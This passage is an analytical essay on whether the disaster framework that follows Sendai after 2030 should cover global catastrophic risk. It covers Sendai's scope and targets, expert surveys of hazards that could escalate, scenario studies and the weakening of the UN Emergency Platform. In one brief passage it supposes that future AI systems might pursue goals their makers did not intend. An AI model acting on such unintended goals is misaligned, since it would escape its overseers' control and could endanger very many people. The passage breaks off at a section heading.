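# Global catastrophic risk in the disaster framework that will follow Sendai after 2030

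## What the Sendai Framework covers and what ends in 2030

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030 is a voluntary agreement among UN member states on how to reduce the deaths, damage and disruption that disasters cause. Governments adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. Disaster risk reduction (DRR) means preventing new disaster risk, reducing existing risk and preparing for the risk that remains. It includes building codes, flood defences, land-use rules, vaccination, warning systems and contingency plans, and most of it happens long before a disaster. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) supports governments in this work and monitors their progress.

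The Sendai Framework ends in 2030, and talks on a successor will probably begin in 2027. One question for those talks is whether the next agreement should address global catastrophes, such as a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, an eruption large enough to ruin harvests on several continents, or a disaster arising from biotechnology or artificial intelligence. The current agreement's scope includes most of these, but it does very little to address them.

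### From Yokohama to Sendai

UN work on disasters began with natural hazards. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN talks, traces it to 1989 in its *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015* (2015). That year, the General Assembly declared the 1990s a decade for reducing natural disasters such as earthquakes, windstorms, floods, eruptions, locusts and drought. The first world conference, held in Yokohama in 1994, produced a strategy that consisted mostly of principles, such as assessing risks, preparing, warning people early and sharing technology. In 1999 the Assembly set up a secretariat for disaster reduction, which later became UNDRR.

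The second conference met in Kobe in January 2005, a few weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and the shock of that disaster made agreement fairly easy. The 168 states there adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action (Kobe is the capital of Hyogo prefecture), which ran for ten years and committed governments to five priorities. It set no specific targets and barely covered health risks.

The Sendai negotiations were harder. Delegates from 187 states argued for five days over money, technology transfer and whether rich countries carry a special responsibility, and many of these disputes had carried over largely unchanged from the climate talks. On the last evening the Japanese hosts proposed a compromise text, which the conference adopted by consensus around midnight. Unlike Hyogo, it has seven global targets. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin calls them "non-binding and aspirational", and a government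 that misses them faces no penalty. Many delegations had wanted percentages, but others, mainly from developed countries, preferred general wording and largely got it. Six of the seven targets contain the word "substantially" and none contains a percentage.

### Goal, priorities and targets

The framework aims to prevent new disaster risk and reduce existing risk by making people and assets less exposed and vulnerable to hazards, and by improving preparedness for the disasters that still happen. Each state has primary responsibility for this. Under the four priorities for action, governments should understand their disaster risk, strengthen the institutions that manage it, invest in reducing it, and prepare to respond effectively and to "build back better", which means rebuilding so that the next hazard does less harm.

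The seven targets go by letter:

- A: lower average disaster deaths per 100,000 people worldwide in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015.
- B: lower the number of people affected per 100,000, over the same two periods.
- C: reduce direct economic losses from disasters relative to world GDP by 2030.
- D: reduce damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of basic services, including health and education, by 2030.
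- E: increase the number of countries with national and local DRR strategies by 2020.
- F: increase international support to developing countries by 2030.
- G: widen access to early warning systems for multiple hazards, and to information about disaster risk, by 2030.

Experts nominated by governments then developed a common vocabulary and 38 indicators for tracking the targets, such as deaths per 100,000 people and the number of countries with warning systems. Both appear in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), and the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed them in a resolution.

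The agreement's term and its targets end in 2030, except for target E, whose deadline passed in 2020. UNDRR will continue, since its secretariat is older than both Sendai and Hyogo. The vocabulary has no expiry date, though states could well reopen it. The 2016 definitions replaced a set from 2009 after the Sendai conference asked for an update. The Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's wider set of development aims, also end in 2030, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023). Governments may therefore be renegotiating both at about the same time.

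### Which disasters the agreement covers

Paragraph 15 gives the framework a very wide scope. It covers disasters of any size, whether they are common or rare and whether they strike suddenly or build up slowly. The cause can be natural or human, and the paragraph explicitly includes biological, technological and environmental hazards. In 2016, experts wrote a vocabulary that defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale", and they tied the scope of all the targets to paragraph 15. Deaths in a global pandemic therefore formally count towards target A, as deaths in a landslide do.

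The Sendai Framework uses three main terms to describe disaster risk. A hazard is "a process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, damage to property, social and economic disruption or environmental harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings, production and other assets where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets easier to harm. For example, a cyclone is a hazard, a coastal town in its path is exposed, and thin roofs, poverty and the lack of a shelter make the town vulnerable. If the cyclone stayed over empty ocean, it would cause no disaster because no people or assets would be exposed.

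Disaster specialists care about this division because it shows that a government can cut risk without reducing the hazard itself. Nobody can stop an earthquake, so governments work on where people build and how well. The division applies less neatly to newer hazards such as engineered pathogens and dangerous AI systems. People create these hazards, so they could in principle prevent them, and exposure loses much of its meaning when a hazard can reach the entire planet.

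UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, have used the definition of hazard to compile a catalogue, the Hazard Information Profiles. The current edition, in UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025), lists 281 hazards in eight groups. UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains that, to limit the original list, its compilers admitted a hazard only if it could affect a community, its extent in space and time was measurable, and people could act both before it and in response. A severe pandemic easily meets all three criteria. Loss of control over an advanced AI system is a harder case, because nobody can say with much confidence where it would unfold or over what period.

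The catalogue also left out compound and cascading hazards, in which one event sets off or worsens another, and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change. A catalogue needs separate entries, so this is sensible for ordinary purposes, but a global catastrophe would probably be a cascade. After a very large eruption, most of the deaths might come from cold summers, failed harvests and export bans, far from the volcano. The first edition came with a recommendation for further work on cascading and complex hazards, and the 2025 profiles have a new section on how each hazard interacts with others.

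### How armed conflict came to lie outside

War is the large exception to this breadth. The draft text at Sendai named "conflict and foreign occupation situations" among the underlying drivers of disaster risk. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that developed countries generally favoured mentioning conflict, while many developing countries wanted to keep foreign occupation and drop conflict. Some delegations argued that both were political issues outside the mandate of the UN's disaster office. The co-chairs proposed deleting both, and delegates eventually did so, although some warned that the targets would be harder to reach without any reference to conflict. Egypt supported the framework but recorded its disagreement with dropping foreign occupation. This deletion only removed conflict from a list of drivers. Twenty months later, the terminology experts explicitly excluded it in a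 note to their definition of hazard. According to the note in the UN General Assembly report, the term does not cover "the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts", or other social instability and tension that fall under humanitarian and national law. Somewhat oddly, the report therefore includes nuclear radiation as an example of a technological hazard but excludes nuclear war, a standard case in the literature on global catastrophe. The deliberate release of a pathogen might or might not be covered, depending on who released it and whether they were at war.

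### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The UN vocabulary has no term for the largest disasters. The usual terms come from existential risk studies, a separate field that developed in philosophy departments and among scientists worried about nuclear weapons and other technologies. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned a review of the field from two researchers at the University of Cambridge. The review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), describes global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could kill at least 10% of the world's population, or drastically change the course of human society, but from which society might recover. Existential risk is the most extreme part of global catastrophic risk and covers human extinction or a collapse without recovery, which most global catastrophes would not cause.

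Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the deadliest on record, caused almost 300,000 casualties by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count, so the 10% anchor is more than two thousand times higher. The anchor is best read as a rough marker of magnitude, and nobody proposes using it to decide which department handles a disaster.

Sundaram and Mani show that the field has not settled on its definitions either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term existential risk, defined it in 2002 by outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, wrote in 2020 of threats to "humanity's long term potential". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, instead describes events that kill everyone, or so many that the survivors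 cannot rebuild present standards of living. The difference matters for a disaster agreement because, under Bostrom's or Ord's wording, an event could be existential even if it killed few people, as long as it permanently closed off humanity's future. An agency that counts deaths and economic losses would have no way to record such an event. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses systemic failure, the destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilisation as its test, without specifying a number of deaths.

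The definitions from existential risk studies mostly describe how bad things are once the harm is done, whereas hazard, exposure and vulnerability describe how the harm comes about. Influenza, for example, fits naturally in a hazard catalogue, but whether an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe depends on vaccines, hospitals, supply chains and how governments behave, as well as on the strain. A list of "catastrophic hazards" can therefore mislead readers if they take the hazard for the whole of the risk.

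### Inside the scope, outside the targets

UNDRR's page for *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, its thematic study of biotechnology and artificial intelligence, places both existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Sendai Framework. UNDRR serves the member states and cannot bind them to this interpretation, but it looks right. Paragraph 15 sets no upper limit on the size of a disaster and no lower limit on its frequency, and it is hard to find any wording that would exclude a global catastrophe other than war.

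None of the Sendai Framework's targets, indicators or priorities for action is designed for a global catastrophe. For example, a national strategy written for floods and earthquakes can count towards Target E, because the indicator does not require governments to have considered a disaster that hits every country at once. The priorities are slightly more relevant, since they include assessing "existing, emerging and new sources of disaster risk" and making regional arrangements for disasters that exceed one nation's capacity to cope. However, those arrangements depend on neighbouring countries still being able to help.

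The definitions rest on the same assumption. The UN General Assembly report defines a large-scale disaster as one that affects a society and requires national or international assistance, and it has no category above that. A strong earthquake in one small country is therefore in the same class as the death of a tenth of humanity, after which there might be no one unaffected to send assistance. According to the experts, "intensive" disaster risk, meaning the risk of severe and less frequent events, is mainly a characteristic of large cities and densely populated areas exposed to hazards such as earthquakes, volcanoes or major storms. One of the framework's guiding principles is that disaster risks have local and specific characteristics even where their drivers are global. That is sound advice for most disasters, but it gives a government little help in deciding what to do about harvests failing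 across several continents.

People who have thought about the successor disagree about whether this gap is a defect and, if it is, who should fill it. Some existential-risk researchers, UN officials and disaster scholars want governments to include provisions for catastrophic risk in the next framework. Others think it belongs in the UN's wider agenda for global shocks and future generations, with disaster risk reduction as one contributor. A third group would keep the framework focused on vulnerability and on the frequent, mostly local disasters that people already live with. A fourth would leave catastrophic hazards to the specialised bodies for health, security and technology, because they think a disaster agreement lacks the expertise and authority to control them.

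## The case for writing catastrophic risk into the next framework

Existential-risk researchers have made their case to disaster specialists mostly in documents written with or for UNDRR. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss policy organisation, did much of this work. The researchers rarely lay out their argument in order, but it has roughly four steps: global catastrophic risk already falls within the Sendai Framework's scope, it is growing, governments neglect it, and the talks on a successor are a rare chance to change that. The hardest step to show is that the risk is growing, although the case may not need it.

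Research on global catastrophic risk has moved closer to disaster research over time. Sundaram and Mani describe its forerunners as scientists who traced single chains of causes, such as the one from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the upper atmosphere and famine. Philosophers then brought much of the field's interest in the distant future. More recent researchers treat catastrophe as a property of tightly connected systems and look for the weak points through which damage could spread. Disaster specialists would call this systemic risk, the risk that arises from connections between systems.

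### Why biotechnology and AI

UNDRR published the thematic study *Existential risk and rapid technological change* for the midterm review, the UN's 2023 assessment of progress under Sendai. Its first author, Maxime Stauffer, works at the Simon Institute. In its summary of the study, UNDRR claims that an existential catastrophe is increasingly likely and that technological development is the driver. The 61-page study focuses on biotechnology and AI because they are major sources of accelerating change. According to UNDRR, the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits, and governments are finding it harder to keep up. Harm can come from unintended effects, accidents or misuse.

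In the briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) consider an engineered pandemic less likely than a natural one but potentially worse, because someone could design the pathogen to spread faster, kill more people or resist vaccines. Their example of slow governance is from 2011, when two research groups independently made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. The public debate over whether anyone should do such work came after the strains existed.

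They single out AI because it is a general-purpose technology, so its dangers can appear under almost any other heading in a hazard catalogue. It could help someone design a pathogen, give bad advice in a military crisis, or fail while running critical infrastructure. They also regard AI as an existential risk in its own right, since future systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend. Their examples of powerful systems include the ChatGPT of early 2023. AI has become far more capable since then, which strengthens this part of their case.

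Very little of this reached the recommendations that governments received. The UN's 20-page summary of the midterm review, dated January 2023, has one paragraph on global catastrophic risk (reprinted in the World Federation of United Nations Associations' guide for student delegates, *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide*, 2025). The UN warns there that the complexity of this risk "is overwhelming conventional governance systems", which governments built for gradual change. The researchers would agree, but the only specific danger the paragraph mentions is crossing planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits for environmental change. It doesn't mention biotechnology or AI.

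The recommendations under the first three of Sendai's four priorities do not mention existential or global catastrophic risk. They mention AI once, as one of several advances that make it more important for governments to share risk data. Some of the recommendations, such as those on scenario planning for complex risks and on stronger global structures for governing risk, would still be useful to a government that wanted to prepare for a global catastrophe. However, a government could carry out every recommendation without considering a disaster on that scale.

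### Ten hazards out of 302

Stauffer and colleagues published their briefing note on 14 September 2023, four months after governments met to conclude the midterm review, so it came too late to affect the review's outcome. The team included staff of UNDRR and the International Science Council as well as existential-risk researchers. They wanted to know which of the 302 hazards in the first edition of the Hazard Information Profiles could escalate into a global catastrophe. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

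Besides reviewing the literature, they surveyed experts and held two online consultations, one before the survey and one after it. The survey went to specialists in all eight of the catalogue's hazard types, from expert groups linked to UNDRR. The team used 254 of the responses, from people in research, government, business, civil society and intergovernmental bodies. For each hazard, they took everyone who had expressed a view and calculated the share who thought it could escalate. They dropped hazards with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest shares:

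- Geological: volcanic gases and aerosols.
- Biological: deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- Technological: nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards related to the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial devices with network connections).
- Social: international armed conflict, and environmental degradation from conflict.

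The scoring rule had a large effect on the list. All 26 respondents who expressed a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. For flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not, a score of 49%. Flash floods therefore missed the list, even though more respondents thought they could escalate than said the same of war. This is a sensible way to keep familiar hazards off the list when they get more votes only because more people have a view on them, but it is less reliable for hazards that few people scored. If experts in general were evenly split on a hazard, five respondents would still all say yes about 3% of the time, and with 302 hazards in the catalogue that could easily happen more than once. Stauffer and colleagues do not report the response rate or the vote counts for the other nine hazards on the list.

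The survey also asked only whether a hazard had the potential to escalate. An expert can confidently say yes about a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the answers do not show how likely any of the ten is, and the authors do not rank them. The survey does show that a good number of disaster specialists accept that some hazards in their own catalogue could have global consequences. This helps anyone raising the subject in a negotiation, because the respondents came through UNDRR's networks and not mainly from the existential-risk field.

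The survey's list of hazards is probably best read as preliminary. Under the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, RAND (2024), a research organisation, assessed six dangers: AI, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. The survey's ten hazards, together with climate change and AI, cover all of these except asteroid and comet collisions, although the catalogue includes near-Earth objects. Algal blooms and the Internet of Things seem out of place on the list. Stauffer and colleagues describe how algal blooms could become a major environmental crisis and how connected devices could lead to significant cybersecurity crises, but neither description comes close to the death of a tenth of humanity.

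The list also includes international armed conflict, environmental degradation from conflict and nuclear winter, which would all come mainly or entirely from war. The UN's definition of a hazard excludes war, so governments could not adopt the list as it stands without reopening one of the harder disputes of the Sendai talks.

Respondents pointed out that the 2020 catalogue had no separate entries for climate change and AI. Stauffer and colleagues treat the two as drivers because they create or worsen many other hazards. Climate change, for example, makes extreme weather and food shortages more likely and leaves governments with less money and attention for unrelated risks. Stauffer and colleagues offered these findings for the catalogue's 2025 update.

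### What makes a hazard escalate

Stauffer and colleagues then list ten features that these hazards and drivers share. They grow exponentially or spread by themselves, affect several continents at once and cause cascades of damage across sectors. They overwhelm the existing capacity to respond, change societies irreversibly and wear down the trust that countries need to cooperate. They are very uncertain, and no government can deal with them alone. Many originate in technology, and many are new.

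A government could prepare for the features on the list without knowing which hazard will come next. This is an attractive idea for a successor framework, which will probably have to last a decade or more. Negotiators could ask countries to plan for any event that stops trade and overwhelms emergency services on several continents, without having to agree on whether AI might cause it.

The evidence for the features is thin, though. Each is supported by an example or two, and some, such as global reach, are nearly part of the definition of a global catastrophe. Others do not fit every hazard on the list. A volcanic eruption, for example, is not new, does not spread by itself and does not involve technology. The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Testing whether the features predict escalation would require scoring hazards that respondents thought less dangerous, such as flash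 floods, to see whether they differ. Until then, the features are more useful as a checklist for planners than for predicting which hazards will escalate.

The authors also pair each feature with a weakness in governance and a past disaster that exposed it. Their example for rapid growth is the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, in which the World Health Organization and the affected countries responded slowly and more than 11,000 people died. The authors acknowledge that none of these disasters was a global catastrophe. The disasters show that governments struggle with large shocks, which few people would dispute, but they are weaker evidence of what would help in a shock hundreds of times larger.

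Several of the recommendations could go into a disaster agreement fairly directly. Stauffer and colleagues want governments to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing, build them into existing contingency plans, and test them periodically. For a global harvest failure, one such action might be a prior agreement to keep food exports moving. Stauffer and colleagues also consider the international definition of a large-scale event inadequate for catastrophes, and they want countries with weak risk governance to get help in building capacity.

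The authors also think that central parts of government should probably handle catastrophic risks, so that these do not become another burden on disaster management authorities. This complicates the case, because in many countries those authorities carry out most of the work under Sendai, and a successor that simply gave them a longer list of hazards would go against this advice. The next framework could include catastrophic risk and still follow the advice if it placed the duty on the whole government. The UN's midterm summary similarly recommends moving responsibility for preventing risk from a single agency to all state institutions.

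### Cernev's four futures

Cernev wrote *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* for the 2022 edition of UNDRR's Global Assessment Report, its main periodic study of disaster risk. Cernev directly asks for changes to the successor framework, which Stauffer and colleagues do not mention in their recommendations. The paper uses a common scenario method, in which the analyst picks two important uncertainties as axes and describes the four worlds at the corners. One axis runs from a world within its planetary boundaries to one that has crossed them, and the other from a low to a high risk of global catastrophe.

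In "Stable Earth" both dangers are low, and in "Global Collapse" both are high. "Earth Under Uncertainty" combines a high risk of catastrophe with a fairly healthy environment, and "Earth Under Threat" is the reverse. Cernev judges whether the world could meet each Sustainable Development Goal and each Sendai target in each scenario. All seven Sendai targets are achievable in Stable Earth and none is in Global Collapse. In the two mixed scenarios, the targets on deaths, economic losses and infrastructure are in doubt. The target on the number of people affected is in doubt in Earth Under Uncertainty and out of reach in Earth Under Threat.

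These ratings are Cernev's own judgements, not based on a model or probabilities, and they partly follow from how the scenarios are defined. A world in which catastrophes are under way and ecosystems are failing will miss its targets. Cernev also claims that the world tends towards Global Collapse without ambitious policy, but a scenario exercise can illustrate this, not prove it.

In both mixed scenarios, Cernev rates three of Sendai's seven targets as achievable: national strategies, international cooperation and early warning. Governments could therefore report steady progress on these targets in a world where global catastrophes are highly likely, while the largest risks went unaddressed. Cernev does not dwell on this, but it may be the paper's best argument for changing the targets.

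Cernev wants the development goals that apply after 2030 to include one on planetary boundaries, with a target for each of the nine. The goals' targets should also cover global catastrophic risk, including hostile acts and the unintended consequences of technology. Cernev would also have the next version of Sendai cover both subjects in its targets and in the data that countries collect. Cernev supports a plan for responding to catastrophes, linked to the disaster framework, but puts prevention first because it is cheaper. Cernev proposes no wording for the new Sendai targets and describes the changes as relatively minor. This seems optimistic, since delegates at Sendai found it hard to agree on the current targets.

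Another difficulty is that definitions of a global catastrophe differ widely. Cernev's threshold is more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, whereas Stauffer and colleagues use the loss of 10% of humanity, which is about eighty times as many deaths. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, so the world may have recently had a global catastrophe by Cernev's definition. An event would have to be roughly 40 to 130 times deadlier than COVID-19 to meet theirs. A provision written for the lower threshold would cover something most officials have lived through and could plan for, while the higher threshold would restrict it to events with no modern precedent. Supporters of an amendment will have to specify which threshold they mean.

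### Does scope make a difference?

The claim about scope is the most secure of the four steps, apart from the exclusion of war. But opponents can reply that if the framework already covers catastrophic risk, any government that wants to act can do so now, and it isn't clear what an amendment would add.

Sendai widened the framework's scope to biological hazards, and COVID-19 was a partial test of whether that changed what governments did. Thirty-seven countries reported COVID-19 deaths through the Sendai Framework Monitor, the online system for tracking the targets, and the UN's midterm summary treats this as evidence that countries were taking up the wider scope. But 155 countries were using the monitor by March 2022, so most of them left out by far the deadliest disaster of the period. Countries reported 237,518 deaths for 2021, compared with a World Health Organization figure of 3.5 million.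 The wider scope seems to have changed what some governments counted, but many others ignored it.

A framework's targets may influence governments more than its scope does. Sendai had a target for increasing the number of countries with a national disaster risk reduction strategy, and that number rose from 55 in 2015 to 125 in 2021. Some of those countries would have written a strategy anyway, and the count shows little about the quality of the strategies. The increase still gives some support to the researchers' view that a specific commitment does more than a broad clause. It also suggests that governments respond most readily to what is easy to count.

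### Is the risk growing?

The claim that the risk is growing is the least certain step in the argument, and whether it holds depends on the hazard. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at one in six per century, and there is no sign that volcanoes are becoming much more active. If that rate is steady, the chance of at least one such eruption during a fifteen-year agreement is a little under 3%. The damage from one may have grown, however, because more people now depend on imported food.

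The claim of a rising trend therefore rests mainly on hazards that people create. Sundaram and Mani report a 2025 study by ÓhÉigeartaigh that divides hazards in a similar way. It finds little potential for human extinction or permanent collapse in eruptions, asteroids and space weather, and much more uncertainty about climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and AI. Biotechnology and AI have clearly become more powerful, but how far this has raised the probability of a global catastrophe is much harder to say, because there is no record of such events from which to calculate a rate. Cernev concedes that assigning probabilities is difficult. In its summary of the thematic study, UNDRR is more confident on this point than the evidence allows.

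However, the case for attention does not depend on a trend. According to the UN's midterm summary, disasters other than COVID-19 killed an average of 42,833 people a year between 2015 and 2021. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million. If the chance of such an event is higher than about one in 19,000 per year, or roughly half a percent per century, it accounts for more expected deaths than all the disasters in the UN's average combined. Many people who study nuclear war or pandemics would put the combined risk well above this level, although nobody can measure it.

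This arithmetic counts only deaths, but ordinary disasters also affected about 150 million people a year over the same period. It also leaves out how well governments can reduce each risk. A government that knows how to build a cyclone shelter may save more lives per dollar by building one than by spending the money on a catastrophe it does not know how to prevent. The calculation is therefore a reason to give catastrophic risk some space in the agreement, but not enough to determine how much.

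### Do governments neglect it?

The best evidence of neglect comes from specific gaps. Stauffer and colleagues point out that no global fund is dedicated to preparing for extreme volcanic eruptions, even though such an eruption could cut the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people. The UN's midterm summary also acknowledges that knowledge of natural hazards has improved more since 2015 than knowledge of human-made ones.

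Research explicitly on global catastrophic risk is also sparse. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database for English-language literature up to 2024 and found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk". They acknowledge that such searches miss a great deal, including informal publications and work on individual hazards that uses neither phrase. The individual hazards get a fair amount of study, with large literatures on pandemics and nuclear weapons, but very little research covers what they have in common. Volcanic winter and nuclear winter would both cut harvests by blocking sunlight, yet volcanologists study one and arms control specialists the other.

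A framework that covers all hazards is a natural place to deal with what they share, which is perhaps the best reason to use a disaster agreement. There is also a national precedent in the US Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The agency deals mostly with hurricanes, floods and fires, but it and the department's science directorate requested the assessment that RAND produced. So a disaster agency can at least commission an overview that covers pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI together. This does not show that it can do anything about AI, and the specialised bodies have a fair claim to be better placed to act.

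### How rare is the chance?

The UN has adopted a new disaster agreement about once a decade. If the next one lasts fifteen years, as Sendai does, governments will not renegotiate it until about 2045, which is a long time in fields that change as fast as biotechnology and AI. UNDRR's *Report of the Midterm Review of the Implementation of the Sendai Framework* presents the 2023 review as another opportunity for states to correct course and upgrade their approaches. The UN's summary of that review contains little on catastrophic risk, which suggests that supporters of including it did not gain much.

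Some useful changes do not have to wait for a new agreement. UNDRR and the International Science Council revised the hazard catalogue in 2025 without a world conference, and government experts wrote the current definitions and indicators after Sendai was already in force. A category of disaster above "large-scale" could be added the same way. But for the targets, 2030 looks like the main opportunity for a long time.

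### Explicit proposals and general calls

In their writing, existential-risk researchers and their partners mostly ask for better governance of catastrophic risk in general. Cernev's paper contains the clearest request for a change to the next disaster framework, but the request is only a few sentences long. UNDRR followed up the briefing note with two online sessions, on 13 and 20 November. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* invited experts to discuss what the findings meant for research and governance, but its stated aims did not mention Sendai's successor.

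Reports from other organisations address parts of this subject. The International Science Council's *Report for the Mid-term Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023) explicitly addresses what comes after 2030. Its stated goal is to help develop a framework that makes risk reduction a key part of sustainable development, but a framework could do that without mentioning global catastrophes. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* to its 2026 report on global risks warns that diplomacy and regulation are too slow and fragmented to match technological change, such as the use of AI in military command. This warning is general, and a treaty on military AI would address it more directly than a disaster agreement would.

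Supporters would have a stronger case if they had a draft text, and the existing recommendations contain enough material to write one. The text could define a class of disaster so large that no unaffected country is left to help, and recommend that each government include at least one such scenario in its national risk assessment. The head of government's office, or another central body, would be responsible for the plan for that scenario, and countries would test the plan from time to time. Countries wouldn't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is or which technology might cause it.

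A loss of sunlight would be a good first scenario. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion people, but a text that mentioned nuclear war would probably reopen the dispute over armed conflict. The text could instead name a very large volcanic eruption, which could also block sunlight and is a natural hazard well within Sendai's scope. Food reserves, alternative crops and agreements to keep trade open would help against the resulting famine, and most of these preparations would also be useful after a nuclear war.

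## The UN's agenda for future generations and global shocks

If harvests failed on several continents, ministries of agriculture, trade, energy and finance would have as much to do as disaster agencies. Responsibility is divided on a larger scale at the UN, where separate institutions deal with food, health, refugees and debt, and each answers to its own governing body. Supporters of the second view think that adding hazards to a disaster agreement would do little to overcome these divisions. They argue that governments lack foresight (organised work on what could go wrong over the coming decades) and someone with the power to convene all the relevant institutions quickly. In their view, a disaster framework would be one part of a wider system that provides both.

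The main advocate of this view has been António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In his September 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, he called for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face". UNDRR later used this line to introduce one of its Global Risk Dialogue sessions. Guterres also proposed a regular UN report on global risks, an Emergency Platform to respond to worldwide crises, and a special envoy for future generations.

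Governments negotiated over these and other ideas for much of 2024. At the Summit of the Future that September, they adopted the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), a wide-ranging political agreement, with a Declaration on Future Generations annexed to it. According to a United Nations (2024) meeting record, one official said that nearly all the ideas in *Our Common Agenda* had been included in these texts "in some form". The Emergency Platform proposal was included only in a very weak form.

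### What the Emergency Platform would have done

Guterres set out the details in a March 2023 policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*. The brief defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for "a significant proportion of the global population" and has knock-on effects in several sectors. Guterres counted at least two this century: COVID-19, and the 2022 rise in the cost of living, which affected food, energy and finance for over a billion people.

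The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, and the second example shows how far it is from the 10% anchor that existential-risk researchers use. Arrangements designed around it would mostly deal with events like those the world has recently experienced. They would also help in a much worse event, but only while most governments and UN agencies were still working.

The brief lists seven kinds of possible future shock, including pandemics, accidental or deliberate events involving a biological agent, large-scale disruption in cyberspace, major events in outer space and unforeseen "black swans". The list has no separate entry for war or AI.

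Guterres argued that the UN is reasonably well organised for crises in a single sector but poorly organised for those that spread across several. During COVID-19, for example, many developing countries could not get enough finance to protect people's livelihoods, and vaccine distribution became politicised and uneven. In April 2022 he improvised a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions. The Emergency Platform would have replaced such improvisation with rules agreed beforehand.

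The platform would have had no permanent staff or headquarters. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General a "standing authority" to convene it. When a shock came, the Secretary-General would consider its severity, how many people, countries and sectors it affected, and whether an existing mechanism could cope. After consulting the president of the General Assembly, the affected governments and the relevant agencies, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, development banks, UN bodies, companies and researchers. Agencies would lend staff from a roster drawn up in advance. Participants would promise money, expertise or policy changes, and be accountable for delivering them. The platform would close after a fixed period unless the Secretary-General extended that period.

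Guterres described all this as automatic, which is a bit misleading. There was no numerical trigger, and one person would have made the judgement after consulting others.

### How governments removed it

Shortly before the summit, Hoffman (2024) collected the objections in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a memo for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Western and northern European countries supported the idea most vocally. Its strongest critics were China and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, although none seems to have dismissed it entirely.

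Several developing countries worried about sovereignty and wanted it made clear that a platform could not be used to intervene in a state's internal affairs. Other critics thought a platform would duplicate the emergency coordination that UN agencies already do. Some thought that the Secretary-General either already had the necessary authority or would need an amendment to the UN Charter to get it. Hoffman also expected the G77 and China to object that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries, while a debt crisis confined to poorer ones would not. The proposal also included no new funding.

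The point about existing authority is a good one, since Guterres convened the 2022 group without a standing mandate and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. A standing authority would mainly have added speed and predictability. The sovereignty objection looks weaker on paper, because the policy brief already promised full respect for sovereignty and the platform could only convene and persuade. But Guterres also wanted every participating international body, including the financial institutions, to report to the Secretary-General on its contribution. That would have given the office real influence over those bodies, which may explain some of the resistance better than the stated objections do.

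The successive texts show how the proposal shrank:

| Text | What the Secretary-General would do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Convene the platform under a "standing authority" | Prior consultation, a finite period, respect for sovereignty |
| First revised draft of the Pact, May 2024 | "Convene and operationalize emergency platforms" | A finite period, no effect on other bodies' mandates |
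| Second revised draft, July 2024 | Develop "protocols for convening and operationalizing emergency platforms" with member states | National ownership and consent, no interference with the Security Council |
| Adopted Pact, September 2024 | "Consider approaches to strengthen the United Nations system response" | "Within existing authorities", no duplication |

Between the first two rows, the negotiators also changed "the Emergency Platform" to lower-case "emergency platforms". Hoffman says this was meant to stress that each platform would be temporary and that no new institution would result. Hoffman expected some type of coordination mechanism to survive, but the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* does not mention platforms, and the phrase "within existing authorities" rules out the new power that Guterres had asked for.

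By mid-2025 the Secretary-General's office had set up an internal task team and written a short paper that maps existing mechanisms and defines terms. The office planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. Guterres separately promised to finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025. The UN's public tracker for the action lists the consultations as the next step and records no finished procedures. Even if finished, the procedures would guide UN staff without placing any duty on governments.

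### A declaration without an envoy

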